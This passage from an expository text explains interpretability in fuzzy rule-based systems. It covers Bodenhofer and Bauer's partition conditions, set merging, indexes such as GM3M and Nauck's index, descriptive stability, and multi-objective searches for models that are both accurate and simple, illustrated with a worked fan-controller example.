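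Readers can also follow a result more easily if few rules contribute to it and one of them dominates. With well-ordered sets whose degrees add up to 1, at most two sets per variable are active at once, so at most two rules are active for the fan, which has one input. With three inputs, up to eight rules can be active, and with ten, up to 1,024. Constraints on the sets therefore do little to make results easy to follow when there are many inputs.

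### Bodenhofer and Bauer's theorem

Most of these constraints began as common sense. Bodenhofer and Bauer wanted to derive some of them from the meanings of the words. Their starting point is that people know how "small", "medium" and "large" relate to each other even if they know nothing about the curves. Small comes before medium, for example, and anything medium is also at least medium. A variable is interpretable, in their definition, if the fuzzy sets preserve such relations. If S(u) is the fuzzy set behind the word u, then for every relation R between words and its counterpart Q between sets,

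R(u, v) must imply Q(S(u), S(v)).

The designer chooses which relations to include, so a variable can be interpretable under one list of relations but not under a longer one.

Bodenhofer and Bauer's simpler example uses the words "small", "medium" and "large", each alone, with "at least" and with "at most", which makes nine expressions. For temperature, the curve for "at least warm" rises with "warm" and then stays at its highest level, while the curve for "at most warm" starts at its highest level and falls with "warm". Warm comes before hot if, at every temperature, "at least warm" is no less true of the room than "at least hot", and "at most hot" is no less true than "at most warm". For normal sets, all the relations among the nine expressions hold exactly when small comes before medium and medium before large in this sense.

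The tuned fan fails this test. At 30 degrees the room is fully "at least hot" but "at least warm" only to degree 0.91.

Bodenhofer and Bauer warn that this version is too weak, because all three words could share a single fuzzy set without breaking it. They therefore add "and" and "or", which brings the number of expressions to 173, and require more relations. Nothing may be "small and at least medium", for instance, and "small or medium" must mean the same as "at most medium". Their theorem states that a variable with normal sets now meets the definition if and only if:

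1. the sets for small, medium and large are in the correct order;
2. all three sets are convex;
3. the three degrees add up to 1 at every point.

The last condition follows from the definitions of the connectives. "Warm and hot" is the sum of the two degrees minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. "Warm or hot" is the sum, capped at 1. If the degrees added up to more than 1 at some temperature, the room could be "warm and hot", although the words should exclude each other. If they added up to less than 1, "cool, warm or hot" would not fully cover that temperature. The tuned fan's degrees add up to more than 1 at some temperatures and less than 1 at others.

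The theorem depends on this particular "and". If "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, as in Zadeh's version, a room that is half warm and half hot is "warm and hot" to degree 0.5, and only sets with no overlap can exclude each other. Bodenhofer and Bauer's version gives 0 for that room, as they want, but it also makes the room "hot and hot" to degree 0. ANFIS multiplies degrees, so its calculations use neither version. The three conditions still make sense for such systems, but the proof does not show that every combination of words in their rules behaves as a reader would expect.

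The conditions also partly solve the problem of rules that compensate for each other. At the peak of "warm" in the original fan, warm is 1 and the other degrees are 0, so the fan runs at exactly the speed in the warm rule. The same is true at the peak of any set in a partition that meets the conditions. The conditions rule out the odd fan whose warm rule prescribed minus 10 percent, because at its peak of "warm" the room was also hot to degree 0.5.

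A program can respect the conditions by adjusting fewer numbers. Three separate trapezoids need twelve numbers, but trapezoids that must meet the conditions need only four, in ascending order: the points where "small" starts to fall, where "medium" reaches 1, where "medium" leaves 1, and where "large" reaches 1. Bodenhofer and Bauer admit that such constraints are harder for many tuning algorithms to handle, but they don't think a painful loss of accuracy is inevitable.

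### Penalties, bounds and merging

A program can also apply constraints by adding a penalty to the error it minimises. Pota and Esposito describe a penalty for distinguishability that squares the amount by which the sum of the degrees exceeds 1. For the tuned fan, this penalty is 0.06 at 27 degrees and 1 at 31. A second penalty applies where coverage is too low. Pota and Esposito favour partitions whose degrees always add up to 1 because these incur neither penalty, but they note that other researchers dispute the requirement. Penalties only discourage bad sets, so a program will still allow some overlap if that reduces the error enough. Researchers later used similar quantities to score finished models.

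A stricter method limits how far each set can move. In *Compact and Transparent Fuzzy Models and Classifiers Through Iterative Complexity Reduction*, Roubos and Setnes (2001) let the corners of each triangle shift by no more than a fixed share of the variable's range, and they put similar bounds on the rules' conclusions. If the limit for the fan were 3 degrees, the peak of "warm" could reach 25.5 but not 31. This protects the sets' starting meanings. However, Roubos and Setnes derive the starting sets from clusters in the data, so the bounds keep the sets near positions that no person chose.

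Clusters tend to produce too many sets. In *Similarity measures in fuzzy rule base simplification*, Setnes, Babuška, Kaymak and colleagues (1998) proposed merging the sets that are nearly the same. Their program divides the area where two sets overlap by the total area they cover. The result is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that don't overlap, and the program merges any pair that scores above a threshold. Roubos and Setnes suggest a threshold between 0.4 and 0.7.

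The fan with four clusters had temperature sets centred at 24, 26, 26.5 and 29 degrees. If each set is a triangle 6 degrees wide at its base, the sets at 26 and 26.5 have a similarity of 0.72, while the other neighbouring pairs have similarities of 0.29 and 0.21. Merging the sets at 26 and 26.5 leaves three sets, each of which a reader could plausibly name. If merging makes two rules identical, the program combines them too. It also deletes any condition whose set covers almost the whole range, because it excludes almost nothing.

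Roubos and Setnes alternated merging with tuning. While reducing the model, their program rewarded similarity between sets so that it could merge more of them, and in the final round it penalised similarity to separate the remaining sets. On a standard collection of 150 iris flowers, this cut a three-rule model from twelve sets to five and from four measurements to two. The reduced model misclassified 4 flowers, compared with 3 or 4 for tuned models that kept all their sets. An intermediate model misclassified only 1, but Roubos and Setnes considered it not very transparent because its sets overlapped. They built and tested the models on the same flowers, so all these error counts are probably too low.

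De Oliveira later worked with Fazendeiro on constrained tuning for the control of drug-induced muscle relaxation. In *Semantic issues in the tuning of fuzzy systems with genetic algorithms*, they tried to keep the words meaningful without sacrificing performance.

### Layers need names

A chain of small rule bases needs far fewer rules than one large one, but *Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* calls it an open question whether the chain is also easier to understand. Magdalena (2019) argues in *Semantic interpretability in hierarchical fuzzy systems* that having fewer rules helps only if the intermediate variables mean something to the reader.

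If the intermediate variable has a name such as "discomfort", a reader can object to a rule such as "if the room is hot and humid, discomfort is low". If a program invented the variable and labelled it z, the rule becomes "if the room is hot and humid, z is low". Even when the sets for z are normal, convex and correctly ordered, a reader can't judge that rule without tracing what z does in the next layer, and a system with nine layers may have eight such variables. Researchers have since asked people to rank layered systems, which tests understandability more directly than counting rules does.

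### Fixed sets against clusters in a desalination model

*Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) compared constrained sets with clustered ones. In forward osmosis, a concentrated solution draws water through a membrane, and the models had to predict the rate of flow. The data were 709 samples from laboratory experiments.

Khaled and colleagues used knowledge of the process to reduce the inputs to three: the molecular weight of the substance in the concentrated solution, the difference in osmotic pressure and the average flow velocity. They gave each input three evenly spaced sets called low, medium and high, and did not let the program move them. This produced 27 rules. They deleted any that accounted for less than 1 percent of the total rule strength in the training data, which left 15. The program then fitted a formula as the conclusion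 of each rule.

| | Fixed sets | Clustered sets |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentage error | 7.0% | about 8.2% |
| Average absolute error | 0.486 | 0.49 |
| Rules after simplification | 15 | 18 |

The absolute errors are almost the same, and Khaled and colleagues kept the best of 100 attempts for each model, so the difference is weak evidence of which method is more accurate. The result does show that fixing the sets doesn't have to reduce accuracy on a problem like this one. With fixed sets, the error was 32 percent at first and fell to 7 percent when the program adjusted only the conclusions.

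It is less clear which rules are easier to read. As printed, the 18 clustered rules include four distinct rules, which appear 3, 1, 6 and 8 times. Four rules with those weights would give the same outputs, a shorter list than 15. But their sets are hard to name. Two of the four pressure sets have the same width and centres only 0.1 standard deviations apart. Khaled and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.115 for the fixed sets and 2.610 for the clustered ones, but the second figure must be a mistake, because their formula cannot give more than 1. The clustered sets do overlap, since the formula gives 0.91 for those two pressure sets, well above the recommended limit of 0.45.

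The fixed sets have their own weaknesses. The formula for their width makes neighbouring sets cross at a membership degree of about 0.14, far below the usual 0.5, so they are easier to distinguish but provide less coverage. After some rules were deleted, no remaining rule covers a high pressure difference with a medium or high velocity. Constraints on the rules' conditions also don't constrain their conclusions. In the rule for medium values of all three inputs, the coefficient of the pressure difference is −0.29, which a plant operator would take to mean that more pressure reduces the flow. In the physical formula that guided the choice of inputs, however, flow rises in proportion to pressure.

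### When a well-shaped set has the wrong meaning

The order condition would rule out the fan with the swapped labels "cool" and "hot", but not a fan whose sets for cool, warm and hot peak at 24, 26 and 28 degrees. These sets are normal, convex and in order, and their membership degrees add up to 1. But at 24 degrees the room counts as fully cool and the fan runs at 10 percent, while someone in the room may well call it warm and expect 40 percent.

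The desalination model has a similar problem. "Medium" peaks exactly halfway between the lowest and highest values in the data, so one extreme measurement would move the peak. Khaled and colleagues invite experts to adjust the positions, and only a step like that can make "medium" match what people at a plant mean by a medium pressure. Alonso and colleagues quote a stricter standard from the machine-learning researcher Ryszard Michalski, who wanted a computer's description to resemble the one a human expert might produce from the same observations. Checking whether a description meets that standard requires an expert's description for comparison.

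*Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems* criticises the field for concentrating on the relation between the model and its user, and proposes starting from what the words refer to in the world. This gives "freezing" a fairly definite meaning. "High" is harder to define because its meaning depends on what is high, where and for whom. Similarly, an office worker and a baker may put the peak of "hot" at different temperatures, and a single curve cannot match both.

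## Attempts to put a number on interpretability

Most constraints on fuzzy sets are either met or broken. If "warm" peaks at a higher temperature than "hot", the two are in the wrong order, whether their peaks are one degree apart or ten. Comparing two models, or having a program search for readable ones, requires a graded measure. Alonso and colleagues consider this need most pressing when a program builds the system from data. Fuzzy researchers therefore proposed many interpretability indexes, numbers meant to measure how interpretable a model is.

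### Size or meaning, rules or sets

*Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) classifies proposed interpretability measures by whether they concern the rule base or the fuzzy partitions, and by whether they concern complexity or semantics. Semantics here refers to whether the words keep their meaning.

| | Rule base | Fuzzy partitions |
|---|---|---|
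| Complexity | Number of rules, number of conditions | Number of fuzzy sets, number of inputs |
| Semantics | Consistency, rules active at the same time, cointension | Coverage, normality, distinguishability, degrees that add up to 1, closeness to an earlier definition |

The complexity row roughly matches readability, and the semantics row comprehensibility.

Gacto and colleagues also classified the published work, in a table with 45 entries running from 1995 to about 2010. Most of the work relied on complexity, which researchers measured by counting rules, conditions, sets or inputs. The number of rules was among the most common choices. Only nine entries calculate how well a variable's sets match the words that label them, though others impose constraints on the sets. Gacto and colleagues concluded that no semantic measure was widely accepted. They expected acceptance to come with use,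 as it had for the number of rules. Use can plausibly make a measure standard, but it isn't evidence that the measure is right.

Researchers did not even agree on what their terms meant. Alonso and colleagues define cointension as agreement between a fuzzy set and a reader's concept. Gacto and colleagues define it as closeness between the model's inputs and outputs and those of the thing it models, which is hard to distinguish from accuracy.

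### What counting can show

Total rule length is the number of conditions in the whole rule base:

L = n₁ + n₂ + … + n_R,

where nᵢ is the number of conditions in rule i and R is the number of rules. A base of 81 rules with four conditions each has a length of 324. If every rule needed only two conditions, the length would be 162, although the number of rules would be the same. Gacto and colleagues prefer this measure to the rule count for that reason. (Alonso and colleagues count the conclusions too, which usually adds one per rule.)

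The original fan and the tuned fan both have three rules and a total rule length of 3, even though the tuned fan's "warm" is hotter than its "hot". The counts are the same because tuning changed only the curves and conclusions, which don't affect either count.

A reader who wants to trace one particular result cares less about the length of the list than about how many rules contributed. The average number of fired rules measures this:

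F = (r(x₁) + r(x₂) + … + r(x_N)) / N,

where r(x) is the number of rules whose strength is above zero for the input x. For temperatures spread evenly from 15 to 35 degrees, F is 1.75 for the original fan. It is also 1.75 for the tuned one. The tuned fan has a long stretch where only "cool" applies and a long stretch where "warm" and "hot" overlap, and the two happen to balance.

The measure also has a technical weakness, because it counts a rule with a strength of 0.01 as much as one with a strength of 1. Bell-shaped curves never reach zero, so in a system that uses them, every rule is always active and F equals the total number of rules.

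Nauck (2003), in *Measuring interpretability in rule-based classification systems*, combined counts with a check on the sets. The index is for classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, and it multiplies three quantities:

index = comp × part × cov.

- Comp is the number of classes divided by the total rule length.
- Part is 1 / (p − 1), where p is the number of fuzzy sets for an input. With several inputs, it is the average.
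- Cov measures coverage. If the degrees at some point add up to h, the coverage there is h when h is at most 1, and (p − h) / (p − 1) when h is larger. Cov is the average over the whole range, so both gaps and overlaps reduce it.

We can treat the fan as a classifier that sorts temperatures into three speeds. Comp is then 3 / 3 = 1 and part is 1 / 2. The original sets have a cov of 1, which gives an index of 0.5. The tuned sets have a cov of 0.61 between 15 and 35 degrees, so the index falls to 0.30.

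That is the right direction, but the product also lets the number of terms and rules outweigh their meaning. If the fan has four temperature terms whose degrees add up to 1, and four rules for the same three speeds, its index is 3/4 × 1/3 × 1 = 0.25, so this sensible fan ranks below the broken one.

### How far the words have moved

A different approach is to compare the tuned sets with the sets the engineer started from. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2010), in *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability*, proposed the GM3M index, the geometric mean of three metrics:

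GM3M = ∛(δ × γ × ρ).

For a triangular set, the three metrics are as follows.

- δ measures how far the peak has stayed in place. It is 1 − |b′ − b| / I, where b is the old peak, b′ is the new one and I is the largest shift that the tuning program allows. For evenly spaced sets, I is half the distance to the next peak.
- γ measures whether the triangle still leans the same way. Divide the width of the left side by the width of the right side, before and after tuning, and then divide the smaller ratio by the larger.
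- ρ is the smaller of the old and new areas divided by the larger.

Each metric takes its worst value over all the sets, so one badly distorted set is enough to lower the index. The index is 1 if none of the sets has changed.

For example, a mild retuning of the fan might move the peak of "warm" from 22.5 to 24 degrees and its corners from 15 and 30 to 16 and 33. The largest allowed shift is 3.75 degrees, so δ = 1 − 1.5 / 3.75 = 0.6. The sides were equal and are now 8 and 9 degrees wide, so γ = 0.89. The area has grown from 7.5 to 8.5, so ρ = 0.88. These three values give a GM3M of 0.78.

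In the badly tuned fan, the peak of "warm" moved by 8.5 degrees, more than twice the limit. The formula gives δ = 1 − 8.5 / 3.75 = −1.27. Gacto and colleagues' tuning method would have stopped the peak at 26.25 degrees, so it can't produce a negative δ. Galende, Gacto and colleagues (2014) later extended the index to systems without those limits and suggested treating zero as the minimum when judging a single set. With that minimum, the tuned fan has a GM3M of 0.

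| | Original fan | Tuned fan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 3 | 3 |
| Total rule length | 3 | 3 |
| Average fired rules, 15 to 35 degrees | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Nauck's index | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Displacement of "warm" | 0 degrees | 8.5 degrees |
| GM3M | 1 | 0 |

The extended index also matches each tuned set with the nearest original one before comparing them. If the temperature scale ends at 40 degrees, the index matches the tuned "warm" with the original "hot", which reveals the problem that tuning has moved "warm" closer to the original "hot" than to the original "warm".

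All this assumes that the original sets matched what people mean by the words. The fan whose cool, warm and hot sets peak at 24, 26 and 28 degrees has a GM3M of 1 until it is tuned, even though its labels mislead people. If tuning moved the sets closer to what people mean by cool and hot, the index would fall even though the labels had become more accurate.

Gacto and colleagues recognise the dependence and say that an expert should supply the original sets if possible. In their tests on nine real-world datasets, they started from evenly spaced sets, with five per variable for the smaller problems and three for the larger ones. A high score in those tests means that the sets stayed close to even spacing. *Exploiting a New Interpretability Index in the Multi-Objective Evolutionary Learning*, by Antonelli, Ducange and colleagues, combines the integrity of the sets and the complexity of the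 rule base into one index.

### Whether a rule describes what the system does

Displacement applies to each word separately, so it can't show whether a whole rule is true of the system. Individual rules can be false while the system works perfectly, as with the fan whose warm rule prescribed minus 10 percent.

Galende and colleagues proposed a Rule Meaning Index, which measures how well a fuzzy system's output matches its individual rules. For each rule, the program runs the entire system on the inputs that best fit the rule's conditions, then checks to what degree the output belongs to the fuzzy set in the rule's conclusion. For control problems, the index is the lowest degree found for any rule. For classifiers, it is the share of rules whose class matches the system's answer.

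The fan's conclusions are numbers, so they can be compared directly with its output, without looking up a degree. The original fan passes at the peak of every set. In the minus-10 fan, the warm rule and the fan's output differ by 50 points at 22.5 degrees. In the tuned fan, "warm" peaks at 31 degrees, where its rule prescribes 85 percent but the fan runs at 68.5 percent.

This index is the most direct of the fuzzy measures because it uses the system's actual arithmetic and changes if an engineer switches defuzzification methods. Galende and colleagues also use it to argue against counting fired rules. They think rules that fire together don't harm the meaning if they agree, and that the problem is rules that contradict the final output. But the index tests each rule only where it applies best, and it doesn't test whether the labels are right. If we swap the labels "cool" and "hot" on the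 original fan, every rule still matches the output exactly.

Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli tried to measure cointension itself. A full measurement would need the reader's own concepts, which are hard to get at. They settled for something they expected any reader to assume, namely that rules obey the basic laws of logic, and called this the logical view. Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2009), in *A Logic-Based Approach for Evaluating Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers*, describe the test:

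1. Treat each rule as a row in a truth table, in which every word is simply true or false.
2. Shorten the table with a standard method for simplifying logical formulas.
3. Turn the shortened table back into fuzzy rules.
4. Compare the accuracy of the old and new rules on data.

The quantity of interest is therefore

gap = |accuracy of the original rules − accuracy of the shortened rules|.

A reader who reasons logically from the words will not go far wrong if the gap is small, but may if it is large, because the rules then only look like logic.

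Bad sets can cause a gap. Suppose a fan follows whichever rule is strongest, "and" takes the smaller degree, and the rules include "if hot and dry, fast", "if hot and humid, fast" and "if warm, medium". Since air is either dry or humid, the two hot rules simplify logically to "if hot, fast". Take a room at 30 degrees that is dry to degree 0.5 and humid to degree 0.5. With the tuned sets, the room is hot to degree 1 and warm to degree 0.91. Each of the long hot rules has a strength of 0.5, so the warm rule wins and the fan runs at medium. The short hot rule has a strength of 1, so after the simplification the fan runs fast. With the original sets, the room isn't warm at all, so the fan runs fast with either the long rules or the short one.

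*Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases* (Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli, 2011) applied the test to classifiers that different methods had learned from a well-known dataset. Some failed, although they counted as interpretable by structural measures. This is good evidence that real classifiers, not just invented examples like the fans, can do well on structural counts even when their rules don't mean what a reader would take them to mean. *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (Mencar, Castiello, Cannone and colleagues, 2011) then showed that a program can learn rules that pass the test, stay small and classify well.

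The test also has limits. It would pass the fan with swapped labels, because logic does not depend on what "hot" refers to. And two sets of rules can be equally accurate but make different decisions, for example if each gets a different tenth of the cases wrong.

### Whether another sample gives the same rules

Hüllermeier's point that a few outliers can shift a fuzzy partition suggests also measuring how much a method's rules change from one sample to the next. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-Based Algorithms* defines a rule learner as stable if two independent samples from the same source lead to similar lists of rules. The paper's interpretability score combines stability with simplicity and, more surprisingly, predictive accuracy.

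Mencar and Castiello (2021), in *Descriptive Stability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, worked out a version for fuzzy systems. Their degree of descriptive stability is the average similarity between all pairs of n learned systems:

DS = 2 / (n² − n) × the sum of K(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) over all pairs.

Half of K comes from the variables. This half is the average of the share of inputs the two systems have in common, the share of words they have in common, and the overlap between the curves that define the same word in each system. The other half comes from the rules. The program pairs each rule with one in the other system to make the total similarity as high as possible, then divides that total by the number of rules in the larger system.

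Mencar and Castiello applied three learning methods to ten overlapping samples from each of three datasets. The first method builds a fuzzy decision tree, the second builds the same tree and then simplifies it, and the third, FURIA, is designed mainly for accuracy.

| Method | Beer | Pima | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy decision tree | 0.902 | 0.832 | 0.873 |
| Simplified tree | 0.850 | 0.675 | 0.694 |
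| FURIA | 0.760 | 0.683 | 0.692 |

The simplified trees are less stable than the full ones on every dataset. Mencar and Castiello suspect that even slight changes make up a large part of a small model's description. If that is right, a model that is easier to read may also depend more on the sample it came from, and a reader who sees only one version cannot notice this.

The two most similar decision trees for beer, with a similarity of 0.999, differed only in small shifts of their fuzzy sets, such as a peak at 17.1 instead of 17.3. The two least similar, at 0.736, had 29 and 24 rules and used different terms for three of the four variables. For example, one described bitterness with five words and the other with four. A rule for recognising a barleywine used colour, bitterness and strength in one tree, while its counterpart in the other used only colour and strength.

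The score can be high even when two systems behave very differently. By this formula, the original fan and the tuned fan have a similarity of 0.79 if we write the speeds as percentages and 0.93 if we write them as fractions such as 0.40 and 0.85, even though one fan speeds up in the heat and the other slows down. The score depends on the units because the formula compares numerical conclusions without adjusting for them. Averaging over so many components also reduces the effect of a serious fault in one of them, whereas GM3M reports the worst case. And a high stability score doesn't show that the rules are true, since a method that produced the same misleading rules from every sample would score 1.

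### A model of the reader's effort

People differ in what they find hard to read. Sabbatini (2026), in *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*, tries to build those differences into the measure. The total effort for a rule base is

E = s^γₛ × W × α^γₐ.

Here s is the number of rules and W is the average effort a rule requires. The factor α is 1 if people can read the rules in any order. If each rule applies only when all earlier ones have failed, α is (s + 1) / 2, the average number of rules a person must keep in mind. The exponents describe the reader. An exponent of 1 is neutral, a larger one gives that source of effort more weight, and a smaller one gives it less.

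The penalty for one rule is C^γ_C × B^γ_B. B is the number of alternative ways to satisfy the rule, so "or" increases it. C is the sum of the penalties for the rule's conditions. A comparison of one variable with one number, such as "petal length is above 5", adds 2 to C. A fuzzy condition adds 1 plus the number of terms in the partition, so "the temperature is hot" adds 4 when the temperature partition has three terms.

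For a neutral reader, each fan rule has a difficulty score of 4, so the whole rule base scores 3 × 4 = 12 for both the original and the tuned fan. If we replaced the words with sharp limits at 18.75 and 26.25 degrees, the total would drop to 7. The model rates a word as harder than a number, which is the reverse of the fuzzy field's founding claim. Sabbatini's reason is that a reader has to connect the word to a range of values. That seems right for someone who must work out the exact output, but less so for someone who wants the gist.

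Sabbatini compared the effort that six rule bases for classifying irises, most of them logically equivalent, required of five types of reader. Each type had a different easiest version. The fuzzy version required the most effort for every type except the "domain expert", who found one ordered list hardest, with an effort score of 44. That same list was the easiest version for the "domain user", with a score of 13.

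These results illustrate the model but don't test it, because no people took part. Sabbatini chose exponents of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 to represent the readers, so the disagreement between them follows from the assumptions. The model also leaves out overlaps and conflicts between rules and the difficulty of their conclusions, which are the problems with the tuned fan.

### Why a universal index is missing

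Alonso and colleagues wrote that "a universal index is still missing" despite years of effort. Their main explanation is that judgements of interpretability depend on the knowledge and experience of the person making them. They recommend objective indexes for comparing models of the same problem and subjective ones for fitting a model to a particular user, two purposes that a single index can't easily serve.

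Galende and colleagues add that the four parts of the taxonomy capture different and sometimes contradictory properties. For example, adding terms can make a variable's words more precise but also make the rule base longer. Anyone who combines such properties has to decide how much weight to give each, and Nauck's product shows how easily a formula that looks reasonable can weight them badly.

Some researchers don't reduce interpretability to a single number. Pota, Esposito and De Pietro, in *Interpretability Indexes for Fuzzy Classification in Cognitive Systems*, use one index for readability and another for semantic interpretability. Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, offer a tool that computes several criteria, and they checked its results against users' judgements. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) translates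 fuzzy rules into rules with sharp boundaries and measures how complicated the result is. Di Nuovo and Ascia (2013), in *A fuzzy system index to preserve interpretability in deep tuning*, proposed making the index a fuzzy system. A fuzzy index suits a vague concept, but somebody still has to choose its rules and curves.

Researchers still have reasonable grounds for wanting a common index. Without one, each team can pick the measure on which its own method does well, and nobody can tell whether the field is making progress. A program that designs models automatically also needs a number to optimize, though optimizing a number creates its own problems.

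In practice, researchers used simple counts instead, which have some advantages. Two people who count the rules in the same list get the same answer, whatever their background. Counting requires no expert or original fuzzy sets, and hardly any computing time. The number of rules or conditions can also be compared with that of decision trees and other rule-based models that have no fuzzy sets, whereas the first version of GM3M applied only to triangular fuzzy sets. Size also matters to readers, because nobody will take in 59,049 rules, however well each one is worded.

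So a very high count is a good reason to reject a model that people are supposed to read, but a low count is much weaker evidence in its favour, as the tuned fan and the classifiers that failed the logical test show. Counting is also not fully objective, because the clustered desalination model can be larger or smaller than its 15-rule rival depending on whether someone merges its duplicate rules first.

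## Searching for models that are both accurate and simple

A program that can count the rules in a rule base can also look for rule bases that are short as well as accurate. Hisao Ishibuchi and colleagues in Osaka began to do this in the mid-1990s. Their first version combined the two goals in one score,

score = w₁ × (training examples classified correctly) − w₂ × (number of rules),

and searched for the rule base with the highest score. The designer had to choose the weights w₁ and w₂ in advance, before knowing how many errors a shorter list would cost. Later versions kept the goals separate and returned a range of rule bases, from the shortest to the most accurate.

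A program searching for models that are both accurate and simple needs a way to compare them on both goals. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. A rule base with 3 rules and 20 percent error dominates one with 5 rules and 22 percent error. But if the second rule base had 6 rules and 17 percent error, neither would dominate the other. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front.

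### Breeding rule bases

With ten inputs, the method that Ishibuchi and Nojima (2007) describe in *Analysis of Interpretability-Accuracy Tradeoff of Fuzzy Systems* allows more than 10⁴⁷⁰ different rule bases, so no computer can try them all. They use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies and discards the worst. For fuzzy classifiers it works like this:

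1. **Encode.** The program writes each rule as a string with one symbol per input. A 0 means that the rule ignores the input, and 14 other symbols stand for fuzzy sets. The string 0102d0 means "if the second input is small, the fourth is large and the fifth is medium large". The program works out the rule's class from the training data, and gives the rule a higher weight if the examples that fit it mostly belong to that class.
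2. **Start.** It creates 200 rule bases of 20 rules each. It builds every rule around a randomly chosen training example, so that even the first rules fit something.
3. **Vary.** It picks two good rule bases, copies some rules from each into a new one, and changes a few conditions at random. Half the time it also replaces the least useful fifth of the new rules, partly with rules built from examples that the new rule base got wrong.
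4. **Score.** It counts the rules and the correctly classified training examples.
5. **Select.** Once there are 200 new rule bases, it pools them with the 200 old ones. Those that no other dominates get rank 1. The program sets them aside, gives rank 2 to those that nothing dominates among the rest, and so on. It keeps the best 200. Within a rank it favours rule bases that have few close neighbours, which keeps the front spread out.

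The program repeats steps 3 to 5 for 5,000 rounds and examines a million rule bases. It then returns the ones that no other dominates, about ten on average for a diabetes dataset. These only approximate the true front, since the training errors kept falling when Ishibuchi and Nojima ran the search for 50,000 rounds on that dataset.

The user then has to choose one of the rule bases. Ishibuchi and Nojima suggest splitting the data several times to see how the error on unseen examples depends on the number of rules. The user picks a suitable number of rules, runs the search again on all the data and takes a rule base of about that size.

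### What a shorter list costs

In one run on the diabetes data, with half of the examples used for training, the front began with a single rule that got 31.8 percent of the training examples wrong. A second rule reduced that to 18.4 percent, and larger rule bases reduced it further. On the other half, the two rules got 26.5 percent wrong, and the larger rule bases did somewhat worse.

Ishibuchi and Nojima repeated the experiment on six standard datasets, using nine-tenths of the examples for training and the rest for testing. They mostly show the fronts as graphs, but they also give numerical results for searches with the older weighted score, each of which looks for one point on the trade-off. The table shows averages over 100 runs for three choices of weights. In the first, one more correct classification was worth any number of extra rules. In the second, it was worth one extra rule, and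 in the third, it took ten more correct classifications to justify an extra rule.

| Dataset (examples, classes) | Rules almost free | One rule per correct answer | One rule per ten correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (683, 2) | 22.8 rules, 3.9% error | 3.4 rules, 3.8% | 2.0 rules, 4.0% |
| Diabetes (768, 2) | 31.5 rules, 24.9% | 6.6 rules, 25.0% | 2.1 rules, 25.5% |
| Sonar (208, 2) | 30.2 rules, 24.8% | 5.4 rules, 23.6% | 2.0 rules, 29.6% |
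| Wine (178, 3) | 4.8 rules, 7.0% | 3.5 rules, 8.0% | 3.0 rules, 8.7% |
| Glass (214, 6) | 28.3 rules, 37.0% | 7.1 rules, 38.5% | 3.0 rules, 42.9% |
| Heart disease (297, 5) | 28.4 rules, 46.1% | 7.3 rules, 46.1% | 1.0 rules, 46.5% |

On the breast cancer and diabetes data, two rules do almost as well on unseen examples as twenty or thirty. The longer rule lists were ahead by more than 4 percentage points on the diabetes training data, but most of that lead came from learning quirks of the training examples. The sonar data needs more than two rules, but five are enough.

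On the glass data, simpler models are less accurate. There are six types of glass and each rule predicts only one, so three rules cannot cover them all. We can learn almost nothing about simplicity from the heart disease figures, because 28 rules were hardly more accurate than a single rule that gives every patient the same diagnosis.

Ishibuchi and Nojima found a clear trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on the training data of all six datasets, but on the test data the pattern varied by dataset. The training result is less informative than it looks, because the program discards every model that another one dominates. If models of more than one size survive, the larger ones must therefore have lower training errors. Testing on new examples is the only way to tell whether their extra rules are useful.

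Accuracy also depends on more than the number of rules. On the glass data, the decision-tree program C4.5 had error rates between 27 and 32 percent, compared with 37 percent for the longest fuzzy rule bases. Part of the gap may arise because a tree can fit its dividing lines to the data, whereas these fuzzy rules had to use sets fixed beforehand.

### Adding the meaning of the words

Gacto and colleagues designed GM3M, the index of how far tuning has moved the fuzzy sets, for this kind of search. Their program starts from a rule base that a simple method has learned from data. It encodes each candidate as a yes-or-no entry for whether to keep each rule and three numbers for each triangular set. It then searches for candidates with low error, few rules and a high GM3M.

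Gacto and colleagues compared the most accurate models from their three-goal search with those from a search for accuracy alone. Over nine datasets, the models from the three-goal search had lower test errors, fewer rules and better-preserved sets. This is surprising, because the search for accuracy alone could have found the same models. They think that pursuing several goals keeps the population varied, so the program explores more possibilities. But the two searches also used different algorithms, which may explain some of the improvement. In Ishibuchi and Nojima's experiments, by contrast, searches with a single weighted score reached lower training errors than multi-goal searches on all six datasets.

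Tuning could also improve accuracy while keeping the sets nearly in place. On one dataset, for example, the model with the best-preserved sets had a GM3M close to 1, and its test error was still about 37 percent lower than that of the rule base before tuning.

In principle, a program could optimize every aspect of interpretability in this way. Galende and colleagues recommend measures from all four parts of the taxonomy, which makes five goals when accuracy is included. But Gacto and colleagues left out the number of inputs because the algorithms of the time could not handle a fourth goal properly. As goals are added, one model less often beats another on all of them, so almost every model ends up on the front and the program has little basis for choosing between them. The designer still has to decide which aspects of interpretability the search will ignore.

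Rey, Galende and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-objective based FRBSs for trade-off improvement in Accuracy and Interpretability*, used the relevance of the rules as the third goal. Relevance is roughly how active a rule is and how little it duplicates the others. They found that rules of low relevance could be important for a good balance, while some highly relevant rules had to be removed. Shortening a list by deleting those that are least relevant, much as Khaled and colleagues did with the least active ones in their desalination model, can therefore remove important rules. Because rules correct and compensate for each other, a program has to test them in combination. *Fairness via Fuzzy Systems*, a 2026 paper listed by Osaka Metropolitan University, uses the same kind of search to study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

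### What the program does with an incomplete index

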